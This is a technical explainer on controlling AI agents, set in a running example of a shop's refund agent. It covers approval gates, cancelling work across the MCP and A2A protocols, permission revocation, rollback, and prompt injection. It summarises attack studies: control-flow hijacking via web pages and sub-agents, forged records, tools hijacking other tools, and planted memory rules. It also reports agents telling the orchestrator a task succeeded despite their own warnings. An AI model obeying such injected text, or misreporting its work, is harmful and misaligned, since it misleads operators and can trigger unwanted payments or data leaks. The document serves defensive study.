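Computer-checked proofs show that, in a model of its decision rules, SoundGate never releases an action that is awaiting approval or has been rejected, never releases the same action twice, and releases nothing more from a cancelled run. The proofs hold for any number of runs and actions. A separate exhaustive search of about 75 million states, limited to four runs and three action keys, found no violations.

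The proofs cover only the model, so the study also checked whether the program follows it. It ran both through 12 million random operations and found no difference in their decisions. Another tool tested the program's decision code with every possible ordering of two competing requests. The proofs do not cover the network code, the operating system or the programming language's standard library.

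During development, random testing produced a sequence that released the same action twice. The exhaustive search then found a second bug, which let SoundGate record a rejection for an action it had already released. This would have made its log misleading.

All these guarantees depend on every side effect going through SoundGate. Suppose the shop connects the refund tool but forgets a general shell tool that can also reach the payment service. The agent could then pay through the shell without SoundGate receiving the request. A tool for finding unconnected actions catches the obvious cases but misses some indirect calls.

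The operating system can provide stronger protection by blocking the tools' network connections to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool would then fail with an error instead of silently making a payment. The study demonstrated this only on Linux, where file changes and communication between local programs needed additional rules.

SoundGate can also become a single point of failure. A tool must not act when it can't reach SoundGate, so an outage stops every refund. That is probably the right choice for payments. An approval request that nobody answers would wait forever, but the shop can set a deadline after which a small separate program rejects it.

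### What the frameworks promised

On sibling leaks, the maintainers of these frameworks could reasonably argue that they never promised the four guarantees. Frameworks run independent branches in parallel on purpose, and a developer who adds an approval to one branch hasn't specified what the others should do. The July study accepts this and bases its standard on what an operator would expect from the word "approval". Whether that expectation is fair depends on the case. If the shop requires approval for refunds, it is entitled to expect the refund to wait, but it has less reason to expect the email to wait too.

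According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps don't run again after a restart, but an interrupted step starts again from the beginning. LlamaIndex therefore tells developers to make side effects safe to repeat. If a run stops after the refund step has paid but before the step ends, the documented restart behaviour can cause a second payment. The "No" for LlamaIndex in the table applies only to completed steps.

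The reply is much weaker where a framework's documentation did make a promise. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a run doesn't repeat completed work. But when Khan crashed a run after its first task had finished and then restored it, CrewAI repeated that task. LangGraph's documentation also says that steps which succeeded before a failure don't run again, but they did when Khan restarted a run after a crash.

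LangGraph's documentation also describes three settings for saving progress. The strictest writes every checkpoint before the next step starts. The fastest writes changes only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so it can't recover from a crash partway through. The strictest setting ensures only that the record is saved. Khan's tests show that LangGraph can have the record and still repeat the work, so this setting doesn't protect against repeated payments, though a developer could easily assume it does.

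LangGraph's maintainers have fixed some of the problems. By July 2026, they had merged a partial fix for steps with a single approval and closed three bugs involving parallel approvals. One maintainer's request for a general solution to steps with several approvals was still open. Khan found that version 1.2.9 fixed two faults that earlier releases had introduced.

*A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a post on LangChain's forum, reports that a component that saves LangGraph's progress can get the top score on the official test even if it lets two workers write to the same run. The post proposes an optional test for fencing, in which a component that claims to give one worker control must visibly refuse writes from a worker that another has replaced. This would protect the record of the run, but the replaced worker could still send a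 refund unless the payment tool made the same check.

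## Stopping work already passed to remote agents and services

A check in the payment tool helps only if the refund hasn't yet gone through that tool. By the time a supervisor presses stop, the system may already have passed some of the work to other companies' computers.

Suppose the shop's refund agent now relies on two outside services. A payment company queues refunds and pays them later, and the parcel carrier's claims agent decides whether to reimburse the shop for the lost kettle. The refund agent submits the $60 refund and opens a claim. It also gives the claims agent a credential for reading the order record and schedules a 6 a.m. job to retry the refund if the payment fails.

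If the shop then kills the refund agent's process, the refund stays in the queue, the claims agent keeps working, the credential still gives access to the order record, and the retry job is still due at 6 a.m. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can outlast the process that created them, including child processes, reservations, and webhooks (addresses that a service calls when an event occurs). A complete stop has to cover all of these, as well as the process itself.

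### Cancelling a request in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A client in the agent's runtime sends a tool call to a server, the program that provides the tool. According to *Cancellation*, part of the July 2026 MCP specification, how the client cancels a call depends on the connection between the two.

Over Streamable HTTP, which works across a network, the client cancels a call by closing its response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Over stdio, where the two programs exchange text through standard input and output, calls don't have separate streams to close, so the client must send a notification with the call's ID and, optionally, a reason.

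Because any disconnection counts as a cancellation, a dropped network connection could cancel a refund that nobody wanted to stop. The client also gets no confirmation of a cancellation with either kind of connection.

A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the call, has already finished it, or can't cancel it. The last exception could be broad. For example, a payment company might treat every refund it has accepted as impossible to cancel.

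A remote service may also send its result before the cancellation reaches it. The specification advises a client that has cancelled a request to ignore any response that arrives later. That is reasonable for a database search, but for a refund the late response may be the shop's only notice that the $60 has been paid out, so the runtime should at least log it.

Timeouts have the same problem. The specification recommends a time limit on every request, after which the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. The client may restart the timer whenever the server reports progress, but should still limit the total wait.

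### MCP tasks

Some tool calls take too long for a client to keep a connection open. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an extension for these calls that replaces an experimental feature from November 2025. The server replies with a task ID instead of a result, and the client uses `tasks/get` to check on the task, `tasks/update` to answer the server's questions, and `tasks/cancel` to request a stop.

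The client declares that it supports tasks, but the server decides for each request whether to create one, so the same refund tool might return a result on one call and a task ID on the next. Once the tool has returned a task ID, the original request is over, and closing the connection no longer cancels the refund. The extension also forbids the ordinary cancellation notification for tasks, so the client has to use `tasks/cancel`.

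A task can be in one of five states.

| State | Meaning | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the call | Whether the payment has gone out |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client | Whether the task has already changed anything |
| `completed` | The call returned a result, which may be an error from the tool | Whether the refund succeeded, until it reads the result |
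| `failed` | A protocol error ended the call | Whether the payment went out before the error |
| `cancelled` | The task ended before completion | Whether any earlier step had a side effect |

The server must acknowledge `tasks/cancel` with an empty reply, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay in `working` after the acknowledgement and may still end as `completed`.

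In the 2025 version, the reply to a cancellation included the task's state. Chang and McCaffrey removed the state because a separate worker often decides later whether to stop, so the reply would usually have given the same state as the next status check. An empty reply is harder to mistake for proof that the task has stopped, but the client has to check again to find out what happened. The extension doesn't require that check. It even lets the client delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, in which case a shop might never learn that the refund had gone out.

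The extension has no method for listing tasks, because many servers can't reliably identify which tasks belong to which caller. It therefore advises clients to save task IDs in permanent storage. If the shop kills the refund agent's process before the agent saves the task ID, the refund may continue without the shop being able to check or cancel it through MCP.

A server can also mark a task as failed and delete it once its time limit has passed, so a "task not found" error doesn't mean that the refund never happened.

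### Cancelling another agent's task in A2A

The claims agent belongs to another company, so the shop might reach it through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for delegating work between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and that the project moved on August 17 into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP.

An A2A task has nine possible states:

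- Submitted and working are active states.
- Input required and authorisation required are interrupted states, in which the agent waits for the caller.
- Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are terminal states.
- Unspecified is a technical placeholder.

According to A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an agent processes a task until it reaches an interrupted or terminal state. An interrupted task can still resume. The claims agent may be idle while it waits for the shop to authorise something, for example, but an answer could start it again. A terminal task can't restart, and the server returns an error if anyone sends it another message.

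Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancellation request attempts to stop the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task with its updated state, or an error if the task had already ended.

A2A also lets a caller list the tasks it has permission to see and filter them by state. If the shop loses its task IDs in a crash, it can search for unfinished claims, which it couldn't do with MCP tasks. The shop can also subscribe to an unfinished task and receive updates until it ends.

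A task reported as "cancelled" may still be running. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for one A2A implementation, warns that this status only acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. According to Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, cancelling a finished task returns its state unchanged, so the output may be "completed". Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the same operation, says callers should expect no more updates after cancelling, if the agent supports cancellation. However, an action the agent had already started could still take effect after the updates stop.

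A2A also assumes that the caller can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. The claims agent might have asked an insurer's agent for a second opinion and given it a credential. The shop might not know about the insurer's agent, and the cancellation reply wouldn't show whether that agent had stopped.

### Three successful stops and a late payment

Zhu and Wang give an example in which every stop signal succeeds but the action still happens. An agent has put a message in a durable queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The message and the reservation both depend on one root, an original source of permission such as a supervisor's approval of the refund on order 1182.

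In the shop, the message might be an instruction to pay that refund, and the reservation might set aside the $60. The supervisor then stops the run. The payment company acknowledges the cancellation, the credential issuer revokes the refund agent's token, and the refund agent's process exits, but an hour later a worker at the payment company reads the message and pays the customer.

| Signal | What it shows | Why the payment can still happen |
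|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation | The server accepted or attempted a cancellation | The queue still holds the message |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The queue accepted the message earlier, and the worker doesn't check the token again |
| Process exit | One program has ended | The queue and the worker run on other computers |

Revoking a token may also leave tokens derived from it active, and a service that stored the result of an earlier permission check may keep relying on it. Short-lived credentials limit how long a lost agent can start new work, but they wouldn't stop this payment either, because the worker no longer needs the credential.

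The shop could ask the payment company to shut down the worker, but the worker may also be paying refunds that other people have approved. If the worker keeps running, the payment company must stop it from using one of those approvals to justify the refund on order 1182. Zhu and Wang therefore want to withdraw one permission everywhere without stopping work that has a separate, valid permission.

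### How to withdraw one permission everywhere

The method starts with a permanent record of permissions, in which each root has a version number. To stop the refund, the shop retires version 1 of the supervisor's permission and moves the counter to version 2 without granting anything under it. The entry that records this change also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under version 1.

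From that moment, the issuer blocks new grants under version 1, so the refund agent can't give the claims agent another credential or widen an existing one. But work that already has permission can proceed, so the queued refund could still go out.

Each service then installs a fence at the point where it accepts side effects. The payment company's fence rejects any payment that depends on version 1. Each service has to learn that the shop has retired the permission before it can install its fence, and a payment accepted during this delay is still valid. The order of entries in the service's own log determines whether a payment came before or after the fence, so companies don't have to compare clocks. After installing the fence, the service issues a receipt for every version 1 payment that was outstanding when the shop retired the permission or was accepted during the delay.

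Work may continue if another permission also covers it. Suppose the accounts team has separately approved the same refund. If either approval is enough, the payment company can switch the refund to the accounts team's approval, provided that approval is current and the refund is unchanged. The payment company must make the switch explicitly and record it. If the shop's policy requires both approvals, the refund must stop.

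A message may also be in transit between services. The payment company could report that it has nothing left to send, then send a message to a bank, while the bank reports that it has nothing waiting just before the message arrives. Both reports would be correct when made. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique ID and require that:

S = T = R

S is the collection of IDs that the services report sending, T is the list fixed when the shop retired the permission, and R is the collection of IDs with a confirmed outcome. An outcome is acceptable if the receiving service accepted the message into a job that it accounts for, the service's fence rejected the message, or the message expired under an enforced deadline. Each ID must appear exactly once in each collection. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

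Finally, the system reports one of three results, which Zhu and Wang call quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. In plainer terms:

- **Stopped:** every service has a working fence, and the records account for all the old work and messages.
- **Not stopped:** the records show that some old work or a message is still active, or that a service accepted an action it should have refused.
- **Unknown:** no remaining work is visible, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

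Evidence of remaining work makes the result "not stopped", even when other evidence is missing. An "unknown" result becomes "stopped" only with new evidence, however long the wait.

"Stopped" means that the old permission can't cause any further payments, but one may already have gone through. Suppose the shop retires the permission at noon, the payment company accepts the refund two seconds later, and the company's fence takes effect two seconds after that. The result can still be "stopped", with a receipt for a $60 payment.

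### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang tested a small working version of this system on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process had already scheduled an action when the test cancelled the task. The worker acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action. The compared cases differed only in whether the system had also retired the permission and installed a fence.

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
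|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The late action went through after the acknowledgement |
| Retired permission, no fence | 1 | The late action went through, and the result was "not stopped" |
| Retired permission and fence | 2 | The fence rejected the late action, and the result was "stopped" |
| Restart, or a process with outdated information | 2 | The fence still rejected the late action, and the result was "stopped" |
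| Switch to another valid permission | 1 | The work continued under the new permission, and the result for the old one was "stopped" |
| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Receipts accounted for both actions, and the result was "stopped" |
| Unfinished job, or message in transit | 2 | "Not stopped" |
| Service that can't provide evidence, or missing fence | 2 | "Unknown" |
| Repeated or conflicting requests for a certificate of the result | 1 | An exact repeat returned the same certificate, and the system refused the conflicting requests |
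| Only one of two required permissions | 1 | The system refused the action |
| Report of an unregistered message | 1 | The system refused the report |
| Attempt to reopen a finished message record | 1 | The system refused the change |

All 17 outcomes were as expected. The first three rows are good evidence that the fence matters, because the same kind of action succeeded until there was a fence to reject it. A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 that the researchers had deliberately altered.

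But no outside provider took part in the tests. The payments and other side effects were entries in a local record, and the "services" were labels within the test program. The tests therefore show that the program follows its own rules, and 17 out of 17 isn't an estimate of how often the method would work in a real shop. They can't show whether a payment company would install the right fence, find every queued job or issue accurate receipts. Zhu and Wang also didn't test token revocation or process exit as the only control, so their case against those signals rests on reasoning, which is sound for any worker that runs elsewhere and doesn't check the token again.

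The paper also proves that the system never reports "stopped" incorrectly under certain assumptions, including that the list of services is complete and that every relevant side effect must pass a fence. These requirements are hard to meet for a shop that delegates work to agents whose internals it can't see. If the insurer's agent is missing from the list, the proof doesn't cover that agent's actions. If the shop lists the agent but can't get any evidence from it, the result may stay "unknown" indefinitely.

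An acknowledgement from MCP or A2A doesn't include a fence or a receipt for earlier payments. A shop with only these acknowledgements should therefore treat the refund as "unknown" and look up the payment before telling the customer anything.

### Rolling back, holding back and compensating

Once the shop knows which actions went through, it may want to undo those actions. Actions that haven't left the shop are the easiest to undo. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, keeps file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and payments in an outbox until the agent's whole task is over. It then checks how the planned actions fit together, and either makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved actions, or discards everything.

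With this design, the refund and the email from turn 4 would wait in the outbox. If the customer writes before Cordon releases them to say that the neighbour has the kettle, the shop can cancel both and has nothing to correct. But holding actions back is awkward when a later step needs their results. If the email has to quote a payment reference, the agent can't finish it until the payment has gone through, so the shop would have to release the payment first.

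Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 45 invented workflows in which an agent would break a rule, for example by sending out a secret or deleting too many files. Without protection, the forbidden action took effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the action. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of failure Cordon is meant to catch, so the result shows that it handles those failures but is weaker evidence that it would handle unexpected ones.

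In tests of Cordon, checking whole tasks had little effect on ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it scored 100% on a set of command-line tasks either way. Approving every risky action in the 45 workflows raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting every risky action reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early.

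Cordon restored local files better than the version-control tool Git. In all 15 trials, it removed all of a failed agent's changes, typically in about four milliseconds, and the task could continue. Two simple ways of restoring files with Git typically left 73 differences, partly because they ignored files Git wasn't tracking, and the task could never continue. A more thorough clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

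Cordon can't roll back an action after releasing it to an outside service. If it crashes around that time, it repeats the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the available information so that somebody can investigate or compensate for the action. It also can't guarantee that it will roll back a change made through a plugin or service it can't monitor.

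Compensation is a new action meant to offset an earlier one. The table shows what the shop could do before and after releasing each action.

| Action | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Change a local file | Discard the temporary copy | Restore an earlier version, if there is one |
| Refund $60 | Cancel the request | Void the refund if the payment company still can, or ask the customer to repay it |
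| Email the customer | Delete the email | Send a correction |
| Give the claims agent the order record | Withhold the record | Revoke access, although the agent may already have copied the information |

A correction email can explain the mistake but can't make the customer forget the first message. Asking for the $60 back may work, but the customer could refuse or may have already spent it. Being able to compensate for errors later is therefore a poor reason to let an agent make payments without checking them first.

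Compensation also needs its own permission, because Zhu and Wang treat it as separate work. The refund agent can't use its retired permission to charge the customer, so the shop has to authorise the charge. It should first confirm that the refund went out. If it charges $60 while the refund's result is still "unknown", and the payment company never paid the refund, the customer will have paid twice for the same kettle.

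## Hidden, delayed and hostile instructions

The 6 a.m. job that the refund agent scheduled will start a run without anyone typing a message. Its prompt may have made sense when the agent wrote it, but by morning the neighbour could have brought the kettle round, and neither the customer nor the supervisor may know the job exists. Agents follow many instructions that their users never see. Most are legitimate, but an attacker who can add text to the places these instructions come from may be able to influence what the agent does next.

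### Legitimate instructions outside the user's view

A customer who chats with the shop's agent sees only the messages. If the system prompt has a rule to offer a voucher before a refund, she can't tell whether the offer came from the shop's policy or from the model.

Tool descriptions are even easier to overlook, because they look like technical documentation. In the frameworks that *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues) examines, a tool consists of a name, a description, a list of arguments and a function. The model chooses tools mainly by their descriptions. A tool can also fetch its description from a remote server at runtime, so a developer who has read the tool's code may not have read the description that the model receives.

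The runtime adds messages, such as errors, compaction summaries and notices that a sub-agent has finished. Skills can add instructions partway through a run. An agent can therefore follow different rules in two runs with the same system prompt.

Scheduled prompts put a delay between an instruction and the action it causes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until a scheduled task, a webhook or a background job wakes them. It recommends that each of these sources write an event to a durable inbox, and that a separate program start runs from that inbox. This is meant to prevent competing runs and lost events, but the inbox also gives auditors a record of why each run began.

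| Instruction | How it could change the refund agent's next call | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A voucher rule delays the refund | The version in use during that run |
| Tool description | A stated limit of $50 makes the agent choose another tool | The text the model received, as well as the tool's code |
| Runtime message | A timeout notice leads to a second lookup | A log of every message the runtime added |
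| Skill | Instructions for lost parcels add a claim against the carrier | The skill's text and the turn on which it loaded |
| Scheduled prompt | The 6 a.m. job requests the refund again | The job's text, its creator and any later edits |

Anthropic defines a session as the transcript of messages and tool calls. A log with only those would omit the system prompt and tool descriptions. The safest record is the complete request the runtime sent on each turn, which contains everything the model read except anything its provider added. This record still doesn't prove which sentence caused a tool call.

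### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Ordinary software stores a customer's message in a field and handles it as text, whatever it contains. A model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing strictly prevents the model from treating a tool result as an instruction.

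A developer also couldn't have the model ignore tool results when it chooses its next step. The shipping record is supposed to affect whether the agent issues a refund, and an error about a missing order number is supposed to make it look up the number. Prompt injection exploits this need to respond to tool results.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between data, the content an agent was asked to find, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent should act next. In control-flow hijacking, hostile content imitates metadata, so the orchestrator changes its plan in response to a problem that doesn't exist.

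A sub-agent can make the deception harder to notice. Suppose the shop's orchestrator asks a document agent to read a customer's attachment, and the attachment contains a false statement about the state of the task. The document agent includes the statement in its report, and the orchestrator receives it with nothing to show that someone outside the system wrote it. The document agent hasn't broken any rule or used an unauthorized tool, so a check on that agent alone might find nothing wrong.

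Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request. They call the sub-agent a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. The request loses its source much as a summary can accidentally weaken a requirement, but here the loss benefits the attacker.

### The March 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested such attacks on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page the researchers controlled. The attack counted as successful if the system then tried to run malicious code, which the researchers normally intercepted.

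The attack's average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and its orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator failed every time. Older prompt injections, aimed at a single agent, succeeded in only 0% to 1% of trials.

A model's refusals therefore did not reliably show whether the system around it was safe. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o did run it after reading the page. In one run, a coding agent refused to write harmful code, so another agent wrote it and a third executed it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in its output, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

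These results are mainly of historical interest because all four models are obsolete. The systems also had an agent that could execute code, and the page could have done much less without it.

### What has changed with newer models

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried three standard kinds of injection on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time. Attacks adapted to each scenario did slightly better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. The paper attributes these low rates partly to weak attacks, and argues that attack development now lags behind defence development.

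Stronger attacks still occasionally succeed. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

The number of attempts matters for a shop that reads messages from thousands of strangers. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned first and had no added safeguards, but 13 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had one. The weaknesses were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, so an agent could be fairly easy to attack on a particular task even if the average success rate is low.

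The improvement was larger in browser use, where the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5. Anthropic's strongest safeguards blocked every attack on Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. These results don't guarantee protection. OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes.

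Other tests found much higher rates. On a set of tasks that included work on legal filings, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured attack success rates of 58.1% against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. An open-weight model did better than the GPT models partly because its limited context made it miss the injected text.

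These tests mainly measure individual agents. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested a whole team led by Magentic-One, one of the AutoGen orchestrators from the 2025 experiments. They gave the team 14 tasks that forced it to change its plan partway through, such as by finding a replacement for a broken document reader. One of the six agents was malicious and used its replies to pursue one of 14 goals, such as deleting data or ending the task early.

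The attacks succeeded in 533 of 820 trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, 428 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 409 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Sol, the two goals closest to the 2025 test, which involved running a harmful script, succeeded in 83% and 84% of trials. Because Magentic-One reads every reply, the malicious agent never managed to skip its own work unnoticed with either GPT model, but it occasionally did with DeepSeek.

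| Test | Claude | GPT | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDyn*, adapted attacks | Sonnet 4.5, 3.0% | GPT-5.1, 5.6% | None |
| Anthropic, within 15 attempts | Opus 5, 2.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% | Muse Spark, 16.5% |
| *DTap*, one set of tasks | Opus 4.6, 9.5% | GPT-5.4, 58.1% | Gemini 3 Pro, 56.3% |
| Mallick and colleagues, malicious agent in a team | Not tested | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% |

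The last row doesn't show that hijacking has become more common since 2025, because Mallick and colleagues gave the attacker control of every reply from one agent, while Triedman and colleagues gave it control of only a page that honest agents read. None of the newer tests repeats the 2025 experiment, so they can't show how far its rate of 45% to 64% has fallen.

Still, Sol's results suggest that a model which usually resists injected text can be far more likely to follow instructions from another agent. Sol was also easier to hijack than the weaker Terra. Triedman and colleagues had found something similar in CrewAI, where data theft generally succeeded more often with GPT-4o as orchestrator than with GPT-4o mini, probably because GPT-4o was better at completing several steps.

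*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) is closer to the earlier setting, since its attacks came from websites that a team of CrewAI agents visited. One attack succeeded in most runs with two of the four models, in half with a third, and never with Claude 4.6, which also warned the user in 92% of runs. The other models gave almost no warning when they resisted, so a user wouldn't have learned that the site was hostile. When the attack succeeded against a GPT model, the user saw only an unexplained crash.

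Protecting each agent separately doesn't solve the problem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied an existing defence to every agent in a small team, then added a prompt injection. The orchestrator and the database agent kept the same plans as before, but the notification agent, which worked from text that had passed through the others, gained a step that emailed job applicants' data to an outsider.

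### A strong orchestrator with a weaker reader

An attacker may be able to use a false record instead of an injected instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a folder of files about fictional events and asked 180 questions that the genuine records could answer. In Claude Code, Opus 5 either read the files or delegated the search to Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. The Codex tests used GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in the same way.

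The forgeries contained clues that a careful reader could notice. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180 for two kinds of forgery, A and B, and for a larger set that combined both with a third kind.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, A | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
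| Claude Code, B | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
| Codex, A | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | 122 | Not tested |
| Codex, B | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

Wang and Mannby found few or no extra errors when the orchestrator delegated to an equally strong model, and none when it delegated a search of unforged files, so the weaker reader seems to be the main cause. But the title overstates the result. Codex's orchestrator was usually wrong about forgery B even when it read the files itself. When the researchers removed the clues from B, both products were wrong almost every time, with or without a sub-agent. In Claude Code's combined test, Haiku alone gave 136 wrong answers, so the orchestrator corrected or avoided some of its errors.

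Part of the problem was what the sub-agent, Haiku, left out of its reports. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it identified that information about their origin was missing in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing information in only 96. Opus gave a wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs and in 54 of the other 84. This is only a correlation, and with forgery A the same omission didn't predict errors.

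In a simulation, five orchestrating models that saw only a misled worker's report repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When they could also see the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. In a smaller test with a real coding product, warning that the files might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

Explicit injected instructions failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. That doesn't show that a shop's agents are safe, because a forged delivery record might still persuade them to pay a refund. Such an attack would be easier to investigate in Claude Code, which passes on the sub-agent's turns, than in Codex, which doesn't show them. The orchestrator may also repeat a sub-agent's mistake to the user as fact. A review quoted in Anthropic's system card found signs that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims without checking them, and Anthropic plans to include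 multi-agent settings in future assessments.

### Tools that interfere with other tools

Hostile text can also arrive with a tool that the developer installed. In a study that appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li and colleagues examined whether one tool could insert itself into the sequence of calls around another. They call this control-flow hijacking too, although the false text is in a tool's description rather than in a web page or report.

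The general cause is that models decide which tools to use, and in what order, based on descriptions written by the tools' authors. The frameworks don't check whether these descriptions are true or whether two tools belong together. Developers often import tools in bundles, and many tools come from community collections with little security review.

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to measure the problem. For each target tool, a model generated a test tool designed to run just before or just after the target. Chord then started a fresh agent, gave it a task that required the target, and recorded whether the test tool also ran. It repeated this five times with different tasks and could revise the test tool if the first version did badly. Further rounds tested whether the test tool could collect the target's data or alter its results.

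| Result | LangChain tools | LlamaIndex tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| Hijacked | 27 | 23 | 50 (about 75%) |
| Data collected | 27 | 21 | 48 (about 72%) |
| Data altered | 22 | 23 | 45 (about 68%) |

The hijacked tools weren't necessarily faulty. A shipping lookup that works correctly would be on this list if another tool could attach itself to it. In the shop, the attached tool might receive the customer's address, or change "delivered" to "lost" before the refund agent reads the result.

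A tool counted as hijacked if the test succeeded in at least one of five rounds. This is a low threshold, and the test succeeded much more often than that on most of the affected tools. The median success rate was 100% for both LangChain and LlamaIndex when the test tool ran before its target. When it ran afterwards, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex.

Li and colleagues started with 281 tools and kept those they could set up without a paid account or a complicated outside service, so the sample was not random. Chord relied on GPT-4o, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The attack also requires the agent to have a malicious tool already. Li and colleagues assumed this and did not estimate how many deployed agents have one, but their results are a good reason to review every tool before installing it.

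### Instructions that take effect later

An ordinary injection affects the run in which an agent reads it. If the text gets into the agent's memory, it can affect every later run that loads that memory, even after the original page has disappeared.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) studies this in Claude Code and Codex, which both keep lasting instructions in plain text files. The runtime loads some of these files at the start of every session. Others enter the context only if the agent decides to read them, often because an automatically loaded file refers to them. Rules in the automatically loaded files are more dependable for the user and more useful to an attacker, because they enter the context in every session.

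The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted hostile rules in its files. Each rule was meant to make the agent expose credentials, use tools without permission or favour a particular brand. Some experiments had a single session, while others had two, separated by an unrelated session that might lead the agent to tidy its files and remove the rule. Claude Code ran with either Opus 4.7 or Haiku 4.5, and Codex with either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.2.

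Planted rules could influence the current session and later ones, but success varied widely with the model and the attacker's aim. The file also differed for each aim, so the study can't show whether promoting a brand, for example, is inherently easier than stealing credentials.

Getting the rules into memory was harder. In an initial exploration, separate from the focus of their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues found that outside content rarely made an agent rewrite its own memory files. Attackers can also use the instruction files and skills that people share online, because anyone who copies one into a workspace adopts everything in it. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious skills altered agents' memory files.

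They also describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's global memory and one of its hooks. The change persisted across projects, sessions and restarts, so it could act long after the user installed the package. Anthropic then closed that route in Claude Code version 2.1.50. The patch doesn't protect a user who copies a hostile instruction file into a project, since Claude Code is supposed to follow instruction files.

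Users can open the files in their workspace and compare them with earlier versions. Memory that the product stores in a hidden folder is harder to check, and few people would think to look there after installing an unrelated package.

Stopping a run doesn't remove a stored instruction either. Suppose the shop discovers a planted rule that makes the refund agent favour a certain payment address. It can end the run and revoke the permission behind the current refund, but the next run would get a new, valid permission and load the rule from the same file. The shop has to delete the rule, restart any session that has already loaded it, and check whether the agent copied it into the prompt for the 6 a.m. job.

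## Defences that limit which step may follow which

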